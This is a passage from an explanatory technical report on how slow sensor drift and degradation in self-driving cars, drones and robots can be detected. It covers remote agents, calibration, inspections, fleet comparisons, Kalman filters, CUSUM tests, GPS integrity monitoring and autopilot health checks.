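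A drone pilot who flies beyond visual range has the same difficulty, because the video and the reported height both come from the drone. A pilot or observer who can see the drone directly has separate evidence. Anyone watching the Amazon drones in Oregon could have seen that they were still in the air when their software registered a landing.

A safety operator inside a car can also see the road through the windscreen. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a test vehicle whose display shows the operator the state of eight components, including sensors, localisation and planning. If the diagnostic software misses a fault, the display shows a healthy status and the operator has to notice the fault from the car's behaviour. The vehicle also saves up to 30 seconds of data from before an incident, which is useful for a sudden failure but far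 too short to show a decline over months.

Remote staff can also make mistakes when the view is good. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in clear weather in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The preliminary report gives no reason for the wrong answer and doesn't mention a sensor fault. The bus's external cameras, some of which record vehicles passing its stop arms, were a source of evidence independent of both the car and the agent.

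All seven developers had assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that a Waymo car could count as only driver assistance during the few tens of seconds when it requests help. If so, the remote agent would be supervising the car and would have only the car's own view to rely on.

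Remote operation produces one useful statistic, the number of help requests per car. If one car starts requesting help twice as often as others on the same streets, its sensors may be getting worse. The cars have to be compared over the same week, because software updates also change the number of requests. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by early 2026, after the software got better at avoiding them. Outsiders can't compare cars this way, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

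### Repairs that leave sensors out of line

A workshop can check a camera against a target at a measured position. In a typical static calibration, a technician places a printed board in front of the car, and the software calculates the camera's angle from where the board appears in the image. This can detect that the camera has rotated even if the picture is still sharp. But the result depends on the technician's measurements. If the board stands 2 metres away and 3.5 centimetres too far to one side, the angle the software stores will be wrong by 1 degree.

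Many ordinary jobs can make such a check necessary, including the repairs on AAA's list and others that S&P Global mentions, such as replacing a radiator or repairing a cracked windscreen. Bad repairs can also harm radar and lidar without moving them. In the component tests by Stowe and colleagues, improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned.

IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* reports a survey of nearly 500 drivers who had crash-prevention, blind-spot or other assistance sensors repaired. About half had problems afterwards. According to Automotive Fleet's *Fleets beware of ADAS post repair problems*, the share was about two thirds after repairs that included a new windscreen, nearly three quarters after crash repairs, and less than half after other repairs.

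The survey can't show how many of these cars had misaligned sensors. Owners can report only what they notice, which might include an annoying warning tone but not a hidden failure in emergency braking. Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey, told Autobody News in *IIHS Research Scientist* that "calibration is the weakest link", but the sample is too limited to show how widespread the problem is across all cars.

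Auto Service World reports that about two thirds of the owners said their repair had included calibration, and that these owners had more problems afterwards than the rest. Calibration may not have caused the problems, since technicians often calibrate a sensor because it is already malfunctioning, and difficult repairs are more likely both to require calibration and to go wrong. The result does show that an invoice listing calibration is poor evidence that the sensor works.

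It is harder to find out how often workshops skip calibration altogether. Up to a third of the owners in the survey may have gone without it, but some of them may not have needed it or known about it. *After the Body Work Comes the Blind Spot*, an article on the consumer website Guessing Headlights, reports that 60 to 65 per cent of repairs need calibration and about a third of insurance claims document it. It attributes these figures only to "large national datasets" and "some reporting". Even if both figures are right, the gap between them includes calibrations that workshops did but didn't document.

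### What a periodic inspection covers

Periodic inspections traditionally concentrate on brakes, tyres, lights and steering. How far they cover driver-assistance sensors in 2026 depends on the country. German inspectors connect an adapter to the car's diagnostic socket to check electronic safety systems. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed adding new tests of electronic safety systems to the EU's inspection rules. Texas, where several robotaxi and robot-truck developers operate, ended safety inspections for most private cars in January 2025. (A later section covers the legal duties.)

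An inspection's method matters as much as its coverage. An inspector who reads fault codes through the diagnostic socket relies on the car's self-diagnostics. This check can reveal that an owner has ignored a warning or that a sensor is missing, but it will miss an out-of-calibration camera that has triggered no warning.

An inspector with a target board would get independent evidence of a sensor's alignment, but the test needs a level floor, enough space and the correct dimensions for each model, and it takes much longer than plugging in an adapter. A quicker option is to look for scratched covers, patched bumpers and loose brackets, and to use the target only on cars that have had a relevant repair. That would miss misalignment from slow sagging, but it would focus on cars with the most likely cause of misalignment.

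### Comparing cars at the same landmark

A fleet operator can check its cars while they work. Many cars pass the same road sign, and each estimates where the sign is. If one car's estimates are consistently off to the left while the others agree, that car probably has a fault.

Suppose each pass has a random error of 5 centimetres, and one car also has a constant bias of 3 centimetres. A single pass shows nothing unusual, because the random error is larger than the bias. But random errors tend to cancel out when averaged. After *n* passes, the standard error, which is the typical random error left in the average, is σ/√*n*, where σ is the error of a single pass. After 25 passes it is 5/√25, or 1 centimetre, so the 3-centimetre bias is three standard errors away from zero. The number of passes needed to reach this point with a bias *b* is

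*n* = (3σ/*b*)²

| Constant bias | Random error of 5 cm | Random error of 50 cm | Random error of 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 225 passes | 22,500 | 2,250,000 |
| 3 cm | 25 passes | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 15 cm | 1 pass | 100 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column applies to cars with ordinary satellite positioning. *A Collaborative Framework for High-Definition Mapping* (2019) simulated position errors of 5 metres and found that the estimated position of a sign became stable as more vehicles passed. That is good enough for mapping, but finding a car with a 3-centimetre bias would take far too long. The comparison therefore requires cars with precise positioning. With a 5-centimetre position error, a camera that has turned by 1 degree can be detected on the first pass, because it misplaces a sign 50 metres away by 87 centimetres.

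Twenty-five passes is also slightly optimistic. The average bias has only just reached the alarm limit by then, so random errors will keep about half of such cars below it. Waiting for about 70 passes raises the chance of detection to roughly 98 per cent. A limit of three standard errors in either direction will also cause false alarms for 0.27 per cent of healthy cars, or about eight in a fleet of 3,000. A workshop can manage that many, provided that the operator doesn't repeat the test every hour.

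The formula also assumes that the error on each pass is independent. If a car passes the sign ten times on a hot afternoon and the heat shifts its calibration, the ten errors may be almost the same, so averaging them barely helps. The problem is bigger when the car uses the faulty camera to work out its own heading, because the camera's error then goes into the heading too, and the sign can appear to be in exactly the right place.

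Operators can learn more by comparing measurements from several cars at several signs. The car is probably at fault if it alone is wrong at every sign, whereas a sign has probably been moved if every car is wrong there. But if a software update or the same ageing plastic affects all cars equally, their measurements will match, and the operator may even update the map to fit the error. To detect such a shared fault, the operator needs landmarks that surveyors have measured with other instruments.

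*Identification of Proxy Calibration Targets for a Fleet of Vehicles* (2023), a patent application, proposes using freshly calibrated cars as the reference. After a check against a workshop target, a car measures walls, signs or poles along its route and shares their position, colour and reflectivity. Other cars then check their sensors against the same objects, and may make a detour to reach one. Each record has a time stamp because rain or snow can change how a surface reflects light. The application is not evidence that any fleet uses the method. If the workshop's target board is badly placed, the resulting error could spread to every car that uses the shared measurements.

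Researchers have tested similar ideas with mobile air-pollution sensors, which also drift. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes ozone sensors on streetcars that were recalibrated whenever they passed a fixed reference station. There were 500 meeting points in ten days, counting encounters within 50 metres and 5 minutes. A vehicle that never passes a station can compare its sensor with that of a vehicle that has, which *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) calls two-hop calibration.

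Comparing drifting sensors with one another works much better when the software accounts for differences in their quality. *Calibration of chemical sensors in mobile wireless networks* (2020) simulated 30 drifting sensors that corrected one another whenever they met. Giving every sensor equal weight reduced errors by about 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant, while optimised weights reduced them by 36 per cent. Larger networks did better because the sensors met more often.

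A roadside sensor can also check passing cars, provided its own calibration doesn't depend on them. In *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026), researchers aligned a roadside radar using a vehicle's lidar detections and satellite track from five calibration runs. This was a reasonable way to combine the sensors' data, but if the lidar had been misaligned, the radar would have inherited some of the error and been poorly suited to detecting it.

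### Planted targets and deliberate faults

Another outside check is to give the machine a test with a known answer, like the black cylinder for safety scanners. Cars undergo similar tests before or soon after they go on sale. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes how the consumer programme Euro NCAP buys cars on the market and compares them in standard tests, and how testers commonly use dummy cars, bicycles and pedestrians. These tests assess a model when it is new, so checking a particular eight-year-old car requires testing that car with a dummy.

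An operator could test a car's fault monitor by deliberately degrading a sensor, for example by putting a slightly cloudy film over a camera in the depot and checking whether the car reports it. In track tests, Stowe and colleagues placed artificially degraded samples in front of cameras, radars and lidars at three levels of severity. They measured the true positions with a separate reference system so that they didn't have to rely on the sensors under test.

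Deliberately added faults can show that a monitor raises an alarm for the wrong reason. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a monitor by adding errors of known size to the readings of five sensors, without changing the monitor itself. Small constant errors could trigger an alarm, but the monitor then often named the wrong sensor or the wrong kind of fault. Its diagnoses became more accurate as the errors grew. A mechanic who trusted an early diagnosis could therefore replace a good sensor and leave the drifting one in place.

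The diesel researchers also tested the monitor with groups of healthy readings, and it wrongly diagnosed a fault in 6.7 per cent of them. All 169 errors came from two of the 21 test settings, both with engine speeds that the researchers had left out of the training data. The monitor wrongly diagnosed 90 of 120 healthy groups in one of these settings and 79 of 120 in the other. An operator who tested it only at engine speeds from the training data would have seen none of these errors.

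It takes many tests to show that a monitor rarely misses faults. If a monitor detects all of 30 planted faults, its miss rate could still be about 10 per cent, since a monitor with that miss rate has a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30 tests. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 successful tests. The planted faults must also resemble real ones. Darkening an image in software tests how the monitor reacts to dark images, but it doesn't test the lens, the mount or the washer.

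The same method can test human supervisors. Airport security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record whether screeners report them. A robotaxi company could add recorded scenes from a hazy or misaligned camera to its agents' queue, with no real car acting on the answers. This would measure whether the agents notice degradation.

Sensor testing seems far from universal among developers. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 27 per cent of participants said they tested sensors. The paper's discussion of sensor testing emphasises deliberate attacks, such as jamming a sensor or feeding it false signals, which differ from gradual degradation such as the slow yellowing of a sensor's cover.

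### Evidence that bypasses the suspect sensor

The value of a check by a remote agent, an inspector or a regulator depends on where its evidence comes from. In the invented fleet described earlier, 0.5 per cent of drives begin with a degraded camera. Suppose the monitor can barely detect this kind of fault, and reports "healthy" for 98 per cent of good cameras and 95 per cent of degraded ones. After a healthy report, the chance that the camera is degraded falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 per cent, so whoever relies on the report learns almost nothing from it.

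Now suppose the car drives past a target board at the depot, a test that 98 per cent of good cameras and 10 per cent of degraded ones pass. After a pass, the chance that the camera is degraded is about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of what it was. This test is more informative because the target's position is known without using the camera.

Someone who supervises AI in the physical world needs at least one source of evidence that doesn't pass through the suspect sensor. Consulting the monitor again will usually produce the same answer because it has the same blind spot, and adding more people who watch the same video doesn't solve the problem either. The independent source could be a surveyed landmark, a test target, another vehicle's measurements or a person standing next to the machine. Crash reports are also independent, but they arrive after the harm has happened.

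The source also has to be independent of the sensor's calibration. On the B-2, the stored correction was wrong, and the roadside radar's alignment came from a vehicle's lidar. In either case, a supervisor who checked only whether the numbers agreed could have missed an error they shared. It is therefore worth tracing each reference back to the instrument that first measured it.

### Cost, delay and scale

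Private owners pay for most outside checks, one car at a time. IIHS notes that a simple new windscreen can cost as little as $250, while cars with front crash prevention are much more likely to have glass claims of $1,000 or more. Calibration probably accounts for much of the difference, so owners, insurers and workshops have a reason to skip it. Checks cost less per car for a fleet, which can use one target at the depot gate to check every car that drives past.

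Supporters of self-monitoring have a stronger argument, which is that outside checks find faults later. If a fault develops at a random time, a yearly inspection finds it after six months on average, and a daily depot check after 12 hours. A monitor in the car can react within seconds. No outside check will catch a splash of mud in time, but for a bracket that sags over two years, a daily or even monthly check is often enough. Remote operators also see video with a delay, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds at the companies that answered Markey's office, but that makes no difference when detecting such a slow fault.

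A large fleet has too many vehicles for people to supervise constantly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But looking at each car's camera images for 30 seconds a day would take only 25 hours of work in total, about 1.5 per cent of the hours that 70 agents provide in a day. Staff could compare these images with pictures taken when the cameras were new, preferably with a depot target in view.

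Rare faults also become routine as a fleet grows. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new batch of quirks into real problems. A misalignment that affects one car in 1,000 each month will probably not appear in a trial with 10 cars, but it will affect about three cars a month in a fleet of 3,000. The larger fleet also passes each landmark more often, so it can find the faulty cars sooner. A privately owned car can't be compared with a fleet in this way unless its manufacturer collects the data, and it may go years without being checked against a workshop target.

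## Whether slow drift can be told apart from normal variation

Between workshop visits, a car can detect sensor drift only from its own data. But a healthy sensor's readings also change with temperature, load, weather and whatever is in front of it. Every approach described so far therefore needs an alarm limit that separates drift from the normal variation seen in unusual conditions.

### One reading, several explanations

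A drone can estimate its height from air pressure, which near the ground falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb. If the barometer's reading falls by 1 hectopascal over half an hour, the drone may have risen about 8 metres, the weather may have changed, or the sensor may have drifted. The readings would be the same in all three cases.

A sensor's reading is *z* = *x* + *b* + noise, where *x* is the true value and *b* is the sensor's error. Adding 1 to *x* and subtracting 1 from *b* leaves *z* unchanged, so the readings alone can't distinguish a change in the true value from a change in the error. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More readings don't solve it, because even a year of them would fit both explanations equally well. The diagnosability theory described earlier helps only when there are other sensors to compare with.

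Software therefore needs separate information about *x* or *b*, often from another sensor. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, estimates the barometer's error by treating the height from satellite positioning as a "non drifting" reference. If the satellite height does drift, the software will count that drift as barometer error.

Software can also check a sensor against what the vehicle is known to be doing. A parked drone isn't moving, so PX4 checks the satellite receiver on the ground and by default doesn't use it if the reported position drifts horizontally at more than 0.1 metres per second. Turning the drone helps reveal errors in the magnetometer, an electronic compass that measures the Earth's magnetic field plus the magnetism of the drone itself. During a turn, the Earth's field rotates relative to the sensor but the drone's own magnetism does not, so the software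 can separate them. According to PX4's guide, magnetometer errors are observable only while the drone is rotating.

Without a reference to compare the sensor against, software can only separate drift from real change by assuming that the two behave differently, for example that the true value fluctuates while drift continues in one direction. This needs no extra hardware, but true values can have trends too. A car's body sits a little lower each year as its springs age, and a drifting ride-height sensor would produce the same readings.

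### How a Kalman filter absorbs drift

Most drones and many robots and self-driving cars estimate their position with a Kalman filter, a program that combines predictions with measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the next reading from its current estimate and the machine's known motion. It then compares the prediction with the actual reading and moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction, *K*, of the difference. This fraction is called the gain, and it should be low when the sensor is noisy and high when the quantity being measured changes unpredictably.

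Suppose a warehouse robot measures its distance from a wall, and the sensor starts to drift by *r* per step. If the residual at one step is *e*, the filter removes *Ke* of it by moving the estimate, and the sensor then drifts by another *r*. Leaving out random noise, the next residual is

*e*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *K*)*e* + *r*

The residual grows until the filter removes as much at each step as the drift adds, which happens when *Ke* = *r*. It therefore settles at

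*e* = *r*/*K*

and stays there however long the drift continues. Meanwhile, the estimate follows the sensor away from the true distance.

With a gain of 0.1, measurement noise of 1 centimetre and a drift of 0.01 centimetres per step, the residual averages 0.1 centimetres. Its random spread is about 1.05 centimetres, slightly more than the measurement noise because the prediction is uncertain too. A test that raises an alarm when the residual exceeds three times this spread goes off on 0.27 per cent of steps when the sensor is healthy and on 0.28 per cent when it is drifting. Over 10,000 steps, which take 17 minutes at ten steps per second, the test raises about 28 alarms for the drifting sensor instead of 27, and the estimate ends up 1 metre out.

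The filter's gain of 0.1 is right for a distance that wanders randomly by about 0.1 centimetres per step, ten times the drift. A lower gain would make the drift more visible, but the estimate would lag behind real changes in the distance.

Tuning a filter to cope with one problem, such as vibration, can hide another, such as sensor drift. When vibration causes errors in a drone's height estimate, PX4's guide suggests raising the assumed accelerometer noise and doubling the largest residual the filter accepts from the main height sensor. Assuming more noise raises the gain on the other sensors, and doubling the gain halves the residual that a drift produces. The guide warns that these changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in satellite speed and air pressure.

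### Adding up small deviations

An average residual of 0.1 centimetres is hard to see in one reading but not in thousands. The British statistician E. S. Page described a test for such small, persistent shifts in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It keeps a running sum *S* and updates it at each step:

*S*ₙₑₓₜ = max(0, *S* + *e* − *c*)

The allowance *c* is usually half the shift that the test should detect, so 0.05 centimetres here. When the sensor is healthy, the residuals average zero, and subtracting the allowance at each step brings the sum back down. When the sensor drifts, the sum grows by an average of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 centimetres per step and eventually crosses an alarm limit. A second sum with the signs reversed detects drift in the other direction.

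The limit depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If the operator accepts one per million steps, or about one every 28 hours at ten steps per second, a standard approximation gives a limit of about 100 centimetres. Growing by 0.05 centimetres per step, the sum would take 2,000 steps to reach that limit. The average is closer to 1,800, because random swings can push the sum up but never below zero. By then the estimate is off by 18 centimetres.

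The same approximation gives the results for other drift rates, with the allowance adjusted to each:

| Drift per step | False alarms | Average steps to detection | Error at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 cm | One per million steps | 530 | 11 cm |
| 0.01 cm | One per million steps | 1,800 | 18 cm |
| 0.005 cm | One per million steps | 6,000 | 30 cm |
| 0.01 cm | One per 10,000 steps | 800 | 8 cm |

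Halving the drift rate more than triples the detection time, so the slower drift builds up a larger error before the alarm. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms cuts the detection time by only a little more than half.

Average delay may not be the right measure of success. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) points out that satellite navigation has a fixed limit on acceptable delay, so the aim is to reduce the chance of exceeding it. If the warehouse robot can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres, the drift must be detected within 1,000 steps, and a test that takes 1,800 steps on average will usually be too late.

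### A wheel worn by a twentieth of a millimetre

The CUSUM calculation assumes that a healthy sensor's residuals average exactly zero. Real residuals seldom do, because the predictions are slightly wrong too.

Suppose the robot predicts its motion by counting wheel turns and travels 10 centimetres per step. Wear has reduced the radius of its wheels from 10 centimetres by a twentieth of a millimetre, or 0.05 per cent, so each prediction is wrong by 0.005 centimetres. This has the same effect on the filter as a sensor drift of 0.005 centimetres per step, so the residual settles at 0.005/0.1, or 0.05 centimetres.

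That equals the allowance, which no longer pulls the sum back towards zero. The test raises a false alarm about every 9,000 steps (15 minutes) instead of every million (28 hours). If the wheels wear by a tenth of a millimetre, the residuals look just like those of the drifting sensor, and the test raises an alarm after about 1,800 steps even though the sensor is fine.

A larger allowance stops these alarms but also sets a minimum size of drift the test can detect. With an allowance of 0.15 centimetres, the original drift of 0.01 centimetres per step would hardly ever trigger an alarm, since its average residual is 0.1 centimetres.

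The filter could instead estimate the wheel radius as another unknown, but then it might register the sensor's drift as wheel wear. Stopping the robot for a few minutes would separate the two, because a stationary wheel adds no error while the sensor keeps drifting. A planned pause may therefore be the best remedy for an imperfect model, if it is long enough for the drift to show.

### Slowly growing errors in satellite navigation

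Aviation engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. A satellite receiver measures its distance from several satellites, and a faulty satellite clock can make one of these measurements drift. The navigation system can check each measurement against the position calculated from its inertial sensors, but its Kalman filter tends to adjust that position to fit the faulty measurement, so the check can miss the error.

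Lee and O'Laughlin's *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System* (1999) simulated an aircraft with such a fault. When the error grew by 2 metres per second, the residual rose well above its normal spread. At 0.2 metres per second or less, the residual never got much beyond one or two standard deviations, which is consistent with the formula *r*/*K*.

Two methods work better for detecting slow drift. One, from the manufacturer Litton, averages the residuals over 10 and 30 minutes. The other, from Honeywell, calculates the position using all the satellites, recalculates it with each satellite left out in turn, and checks for a growing gap between the results.

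Bhatti, Ochieng and Feng (2011), in *Performance of rate detector algorithms for an integrated GPS/INS system*, tested similar methods on recordings from a van with a high-grade inertial unit. They added an artificial error to the measured distance from one satellite, growing at 0.1 metres per second. The last column of the table shows the drift rate multiplied by the detection time, which is the error in that distance, not in the vehicle's position.

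| Test | Drift rate | Method | Time to detection | Distance error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and O'Laughlin, simulated aircraft | 0.1 m/s | Both | 25 minutes | 150 m |
| | 0.5 m/s | Both | 10 minutes | 300 m |
| | 2 m/s | Both | 5 minutes | 600 m |
| Bhatti and colleagues, van | 0.1 m/s | Averaged residuals | 320 seconds | 32 m |
| | 0.1 m/s | Leaving out a satellite | 250 seconds | 25 m |
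| | 0.1 m/s | Rate detector | 40 seconds | 4 m |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the signals. The US government deliberately degraded civilian GPS until 2000, and the simulated filters had to allow for that. The filters also processed data only every 2.5 minutes, in which time the fastest error grows by 300 metres. This long interval helps explain why faster faults caused larger errors before detection, unlike in the CUSUM example. The simulations left out random measurement noise, so real detection times would vary.

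Drift is harder to detect with fewer references. When only three healthy satellites were in view, an error growing by 0.5 metres per second took 32.5 minutes to detect with Honeywell's method and 40 minutes with Litton's, instead of 10. By then the distance was wrong by about a kilometre.

Aviation also needs a guarantee that the system will detect 99.9 per cent of dangerous errors. Honeywell's method offers one by design, but its guaranteed error bound grew to 1,700 metres in the slowest case. The landing approach allowed 555 metres, so the approach would have been unavailable for almost 45 minutes. The bound in Litton's method was a little over 400 metres, but nobody can derive the method's detection rate from theory, and Lee and O'Laughlin would have needed far more simulations to confirm the manufacturer's claim.

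The rate detector is a second filter that estimates how fast the averaged residuals are growing. It raises an alarm when that rate reaches a threshold, which can happen before the residuals get large. In simulations, it cut detection time by 40 per cent. The original version didn't work well on the van's data, because the healthy residuals contained small constant biases that were absent from the simulation. Bhatti and colleagues added another unknown to the filter to absorb the bias, and the detector then found the fault in 40 seconds.

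That result is promising, but it comes from a test of one artificial fault in one recording, the same recording that had revealed the bias. The detector also took 8 minutes to settle before it could detect anything, compared with 100 and 210 seconds for the older methods. The test did not measure how often the detector raises false alarms on long drives, where small biases would do the most harm.

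Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A novel integrity monitoring method for slowly growing errors*, still rank these errors as the worst category of latent failure. Attackers can exploit the difficulty of detecting slow drift by broadcasting false satellite signals that gradually shift a vehicle's estimated position. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier method that needed 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position would be 75 metres out. Another method, based on cheap inertial sensors, took 3 minutes.

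Lee and O'Laughlin expected the ground stations that control the GPS satellites to find the slowest-growing errors before they became large enough to matter. Aircraft can rely on this outside check because the fault is in a satellite, which the stations track constantly. A worn camera mount has no such check, except perhaps in a fleet that compares its cars with one another.

### Health checks in drone autopilots

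PX4 and its main open-source rival, ArduPilot, publish their alarm limits, so anyone can check what would set off an alarm. The values below are PX4's defaults, from its *Parameter Reference*, and ArduPilot's limits, from its *EKF Failsafe*.

| Check | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PX4: satellite position and speed, air pressure | Residual of 5 standard deviations | Ignore the reading |
| PX4: magnetometer | 3 standard deviations | Ignore the reading |
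| PX4: heading | 2.6 standard deviations | Ignore the reading |
| PX4: gyroscopes compared | Differences above 7° per second, adding up to 15° | Declare the sensor faulty |
| PX4: accelerometers compared | Differences above 1 m/s², adding up to 2 m/s | Declare the sensor faulty |
| ArduPilot: position, speed and compass | Two of the three error scores above a set limit (0.8 in its example) for 1 second | Usually land, if flying autonomously |
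| ArduPilot: satellite position outside its limit | About 7 seconds | Reset the estimate to the satellite position |

Limits on single residuals are meant to reject bad readings, such as a satellite position that suddenly jumps, and they do that well. They are nearly useless against drift. In the warehouse example, a limit of 5 standard deviations would be 5.3 centimetres, and the sensor would have to drift about 50 times faster for the average residual to reach it.

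PX4's comparison of gyroscopes adds up differences over time, much like a CUSUM test with an allowance so large that a constant difference of 6 degrees per second would never count. Without correction, that difference would turn the estimated heading through a full circle in a minute. The comparison also requires several filters running in parallel, each with a different set of sensors. By default, PX4 runs only one, which according to its guide doesn't protect against a sensor that delivers seriously inaccurate data. PX4 lists sudden changes in bias, saturated sensors and stuck data as faults that parallel filters can detect, but doesn't list slow drift.

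PX4 corrects most inertial sensor drift during flight. Its filter estimates each sensor's bias and subtracts it, up to 0.4 m/s² for accelerometers and about 9 degrees per second for gyroscopes. This correction helps because satellite positioning provides a separate measure of the drone's motion. The flight log records the estimated biases, so an operator could track them across flights and replace a sensor before its correction reaches the limit. Temperature also changes the bias, which makes this tracking harder. PX4's guidance is to replace or insulate a gyroscope only if its bias changes by more than 3 degrees per second as it warms up, so smaller changes count as normal.

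ArduPilot can also run several filters, which it calls lanes, and switch to another when the active one builds up more error. By default, all lanes use the same satellite receiver, barometer and compass, and only the inertial sensors differ. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* shows simulated tests in which the lanes also used different units of the other sensors. The software switched lanes after an airspeed sensor or barometer froze, a satellite receiver became noisy, or a compass's offset changed. The frozen sensors caused a switch only once the aircraft changed speed or height, as with the frozen vanes at Perpignan. None of the tests involved slow drift. A filter follows a drifting sensor, which keeps the residuals small, so the lane with that sensor might score better than one with a healthy but noisier sensor.

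ArduPilot resets to the satellite position after its filter has rejected that position for seven seconds. It does this because errors from cheap inertial sensors grow quickly, so after a while the satellite position is more likely to be right. But if the satellite position is wrong and stays wrong, the filter restarts from the wrong position.

PX4's default mode also resets to the satellite position when it has no other position source. Its alternative mode instead labels the satellite data as faulty, but it will reject even good satellite data if the drone's own estimate has drifted too far. No setting avoids both errors, because the software can detect that the two positions disagree but not which one is wrong. When a drone starts up with a faulty satellite position, PX4 has no earlier estimate to compare it with and relies on the operator to notice the wrong position on the map.

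Most documented failures involve faster faults. ArduPilot's guide shows a flight in which interference, probably from a radio tower, gave a drone false positions and speeds. The drone switched to landing soon after both error scores passed 0.8.

A worn part may have caused a more serious incident at a drone show in Durham, England, on 29 March 2025. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, reported that one of 540 drones left its planned path and climbed to 196 metres. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety area. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong satellite and height estimates.

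In this case a worn motor may have distorted the estimates without permanently damaging the sensors. Strong vibration can push accelerometers beyond their measuring range, which makes the filter miscalculate the climb rate. ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe* checks whether, for at least a second, the residuals for both vertical speed and height are positive and the speed error score is high. A rule like this can identify the cause as well as detect the fault, but engineers can write one only for a failure that someone has already seen.

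Temperature can also change a bias faster than the filter can track. In *Compass Errors*, a forum thread about a drone whose heading flipped by 180 degrees before it crashed, one reply suggests that the gyroscopes may have cooled too quickly in cold air for PX4 to track the change in bias. Such cooling on a cold morning would also set off an alarm for fast-changing bias.

### Baselines that follow the fault

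Even the slowest navigation errors develop quickly compared with wear. A bracket that sags by 1 degree in two years moves by about 0.0014 degrees a day, which has practically no effect on the residuals during any one drive. To detect the sag, software has to compare readings over months, which requires a stored record of what is normal.

Many monitors update this record continuously so that seasons and new roads don't set off alarms. The usual method is a moving average that shifts a small fraction *a* of the way towards each new value. This is the same update as the Kalman filter's, with *a* in place of *K*, so the difference between a steadily drifting reading and its baseline settles at *r*/*a*.

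Suppose a film on a camera lens reduces image contrast by 0.05 percentage points a day, and the monitor moves its baseline a thirtieth of the way towards the current value every day. The gap between the baseline and the current value settles at 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 points. An alarm set at 10 points will never go off, even though the camera loses more than 36 points of contrast in two years. The surveillance-camera alarm described earlier, which compares each image with the last 12 normal ones, has an extreme case of the same weakness.

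If the alarm compared contrast with a fixed baseline from when the camera was new, it would go off after 200 days. But if low sun and wet roads also lowered contrast by 15 points every winter, the alarm would go off every winter even with a clean lens. Raising the limit to 20 points would prevent that, but in summer the film would then take 400 days to set off the alarm.

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the seasonal effect. The film would then show up as a difference of about 18 points, but only after the first year. Separate baselines for different temperatures, speeds and light levels work sooner, provided the monitor has collected enough data from healthy sensors for each. A car delivered in spring has no winter baseline until its sensors are more than half a year old. Gaps like this caused the diesel monitor's false alarms described in the previous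 section.

One compromise is to let the baseline adapt but limit how far it can move from its original value, as PX4 does with its bias corrections. The limit has to allow for normal variation. If temperature alone moves a gyroscope's bias by 2 degrees per second, the limit has to be larger than that, so drift of the same size can go unnoticed.

Measuring under repeatable conditions narrows the range of normal variation. If a robot measures the same target every night, from the same charging dock and under the same lamp, its readings vary little with the seasons, so they can be held to a tight limit around a fixed baseline. The dock and target must not move, and staff must record a new baseline after every sensor replacement, with the sensor clean and correctly mounted.

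## How much degradation changes a machine's behaviour, and whether it gives a warning

A sensor fault matters only if it changes what the machine does. A car with a scratched lens may still brake for every obstacle. It may brake less reliably but warn the driver, who can then take more care or book a repair. Or it may brake less reliably without warning the driver, who keeps relying on it. Performance figures alone can't distinguish the last two cases, so a test must also record warnings.

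Few public tests of production cars measure both how much degradation changes the car's behaviour and whether the car gives a warning. The main one is an NHTSA study in which Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested sensors on their own and then three cars.

### Tar, filler and tree sap at three strengths

The team searched repair shops and scrapyards for worn parts but found too little variety, so it created artificial wear on clear acrylic sheets for cameras and lidars and on plastic panels for radars. The researchers could move the sheets and panels from one sensor to the next, so every sensor faced the same damage. After tests with stationary targets, they kept the ten kinds of wear with the strongest and most distinct effects.

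Five of the ten treatments were for optical sensors: silicone sealant (imitating tree sap), sandblasting (pits and scratches), vapour from heated plastic, coloured tint, and shellac (a resin varnish). The other five were for radar: blacktop sealant (road tar), body filler over metal mesh (a bad bumper repair), spruce needles, epoxy resin, and epoxy reinforced with steel. Each treatment had a light, a medium and a heavy version. For example, shellac was applied in 3, 6 or 12 coats, and the steel-reinforced epoxy was roughly 1.6, 3.2 or 4.8 millimetres thick.

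The degradation strengths don't correspond to years of use. The team began with extreme samples to find out whether the sensors reacted at all, then derived the milder ones from those. A failure under the light version is therefore more worrying than one under the heavy version, which is only weak evidence of how an ordinary ten-year-old car would behave.

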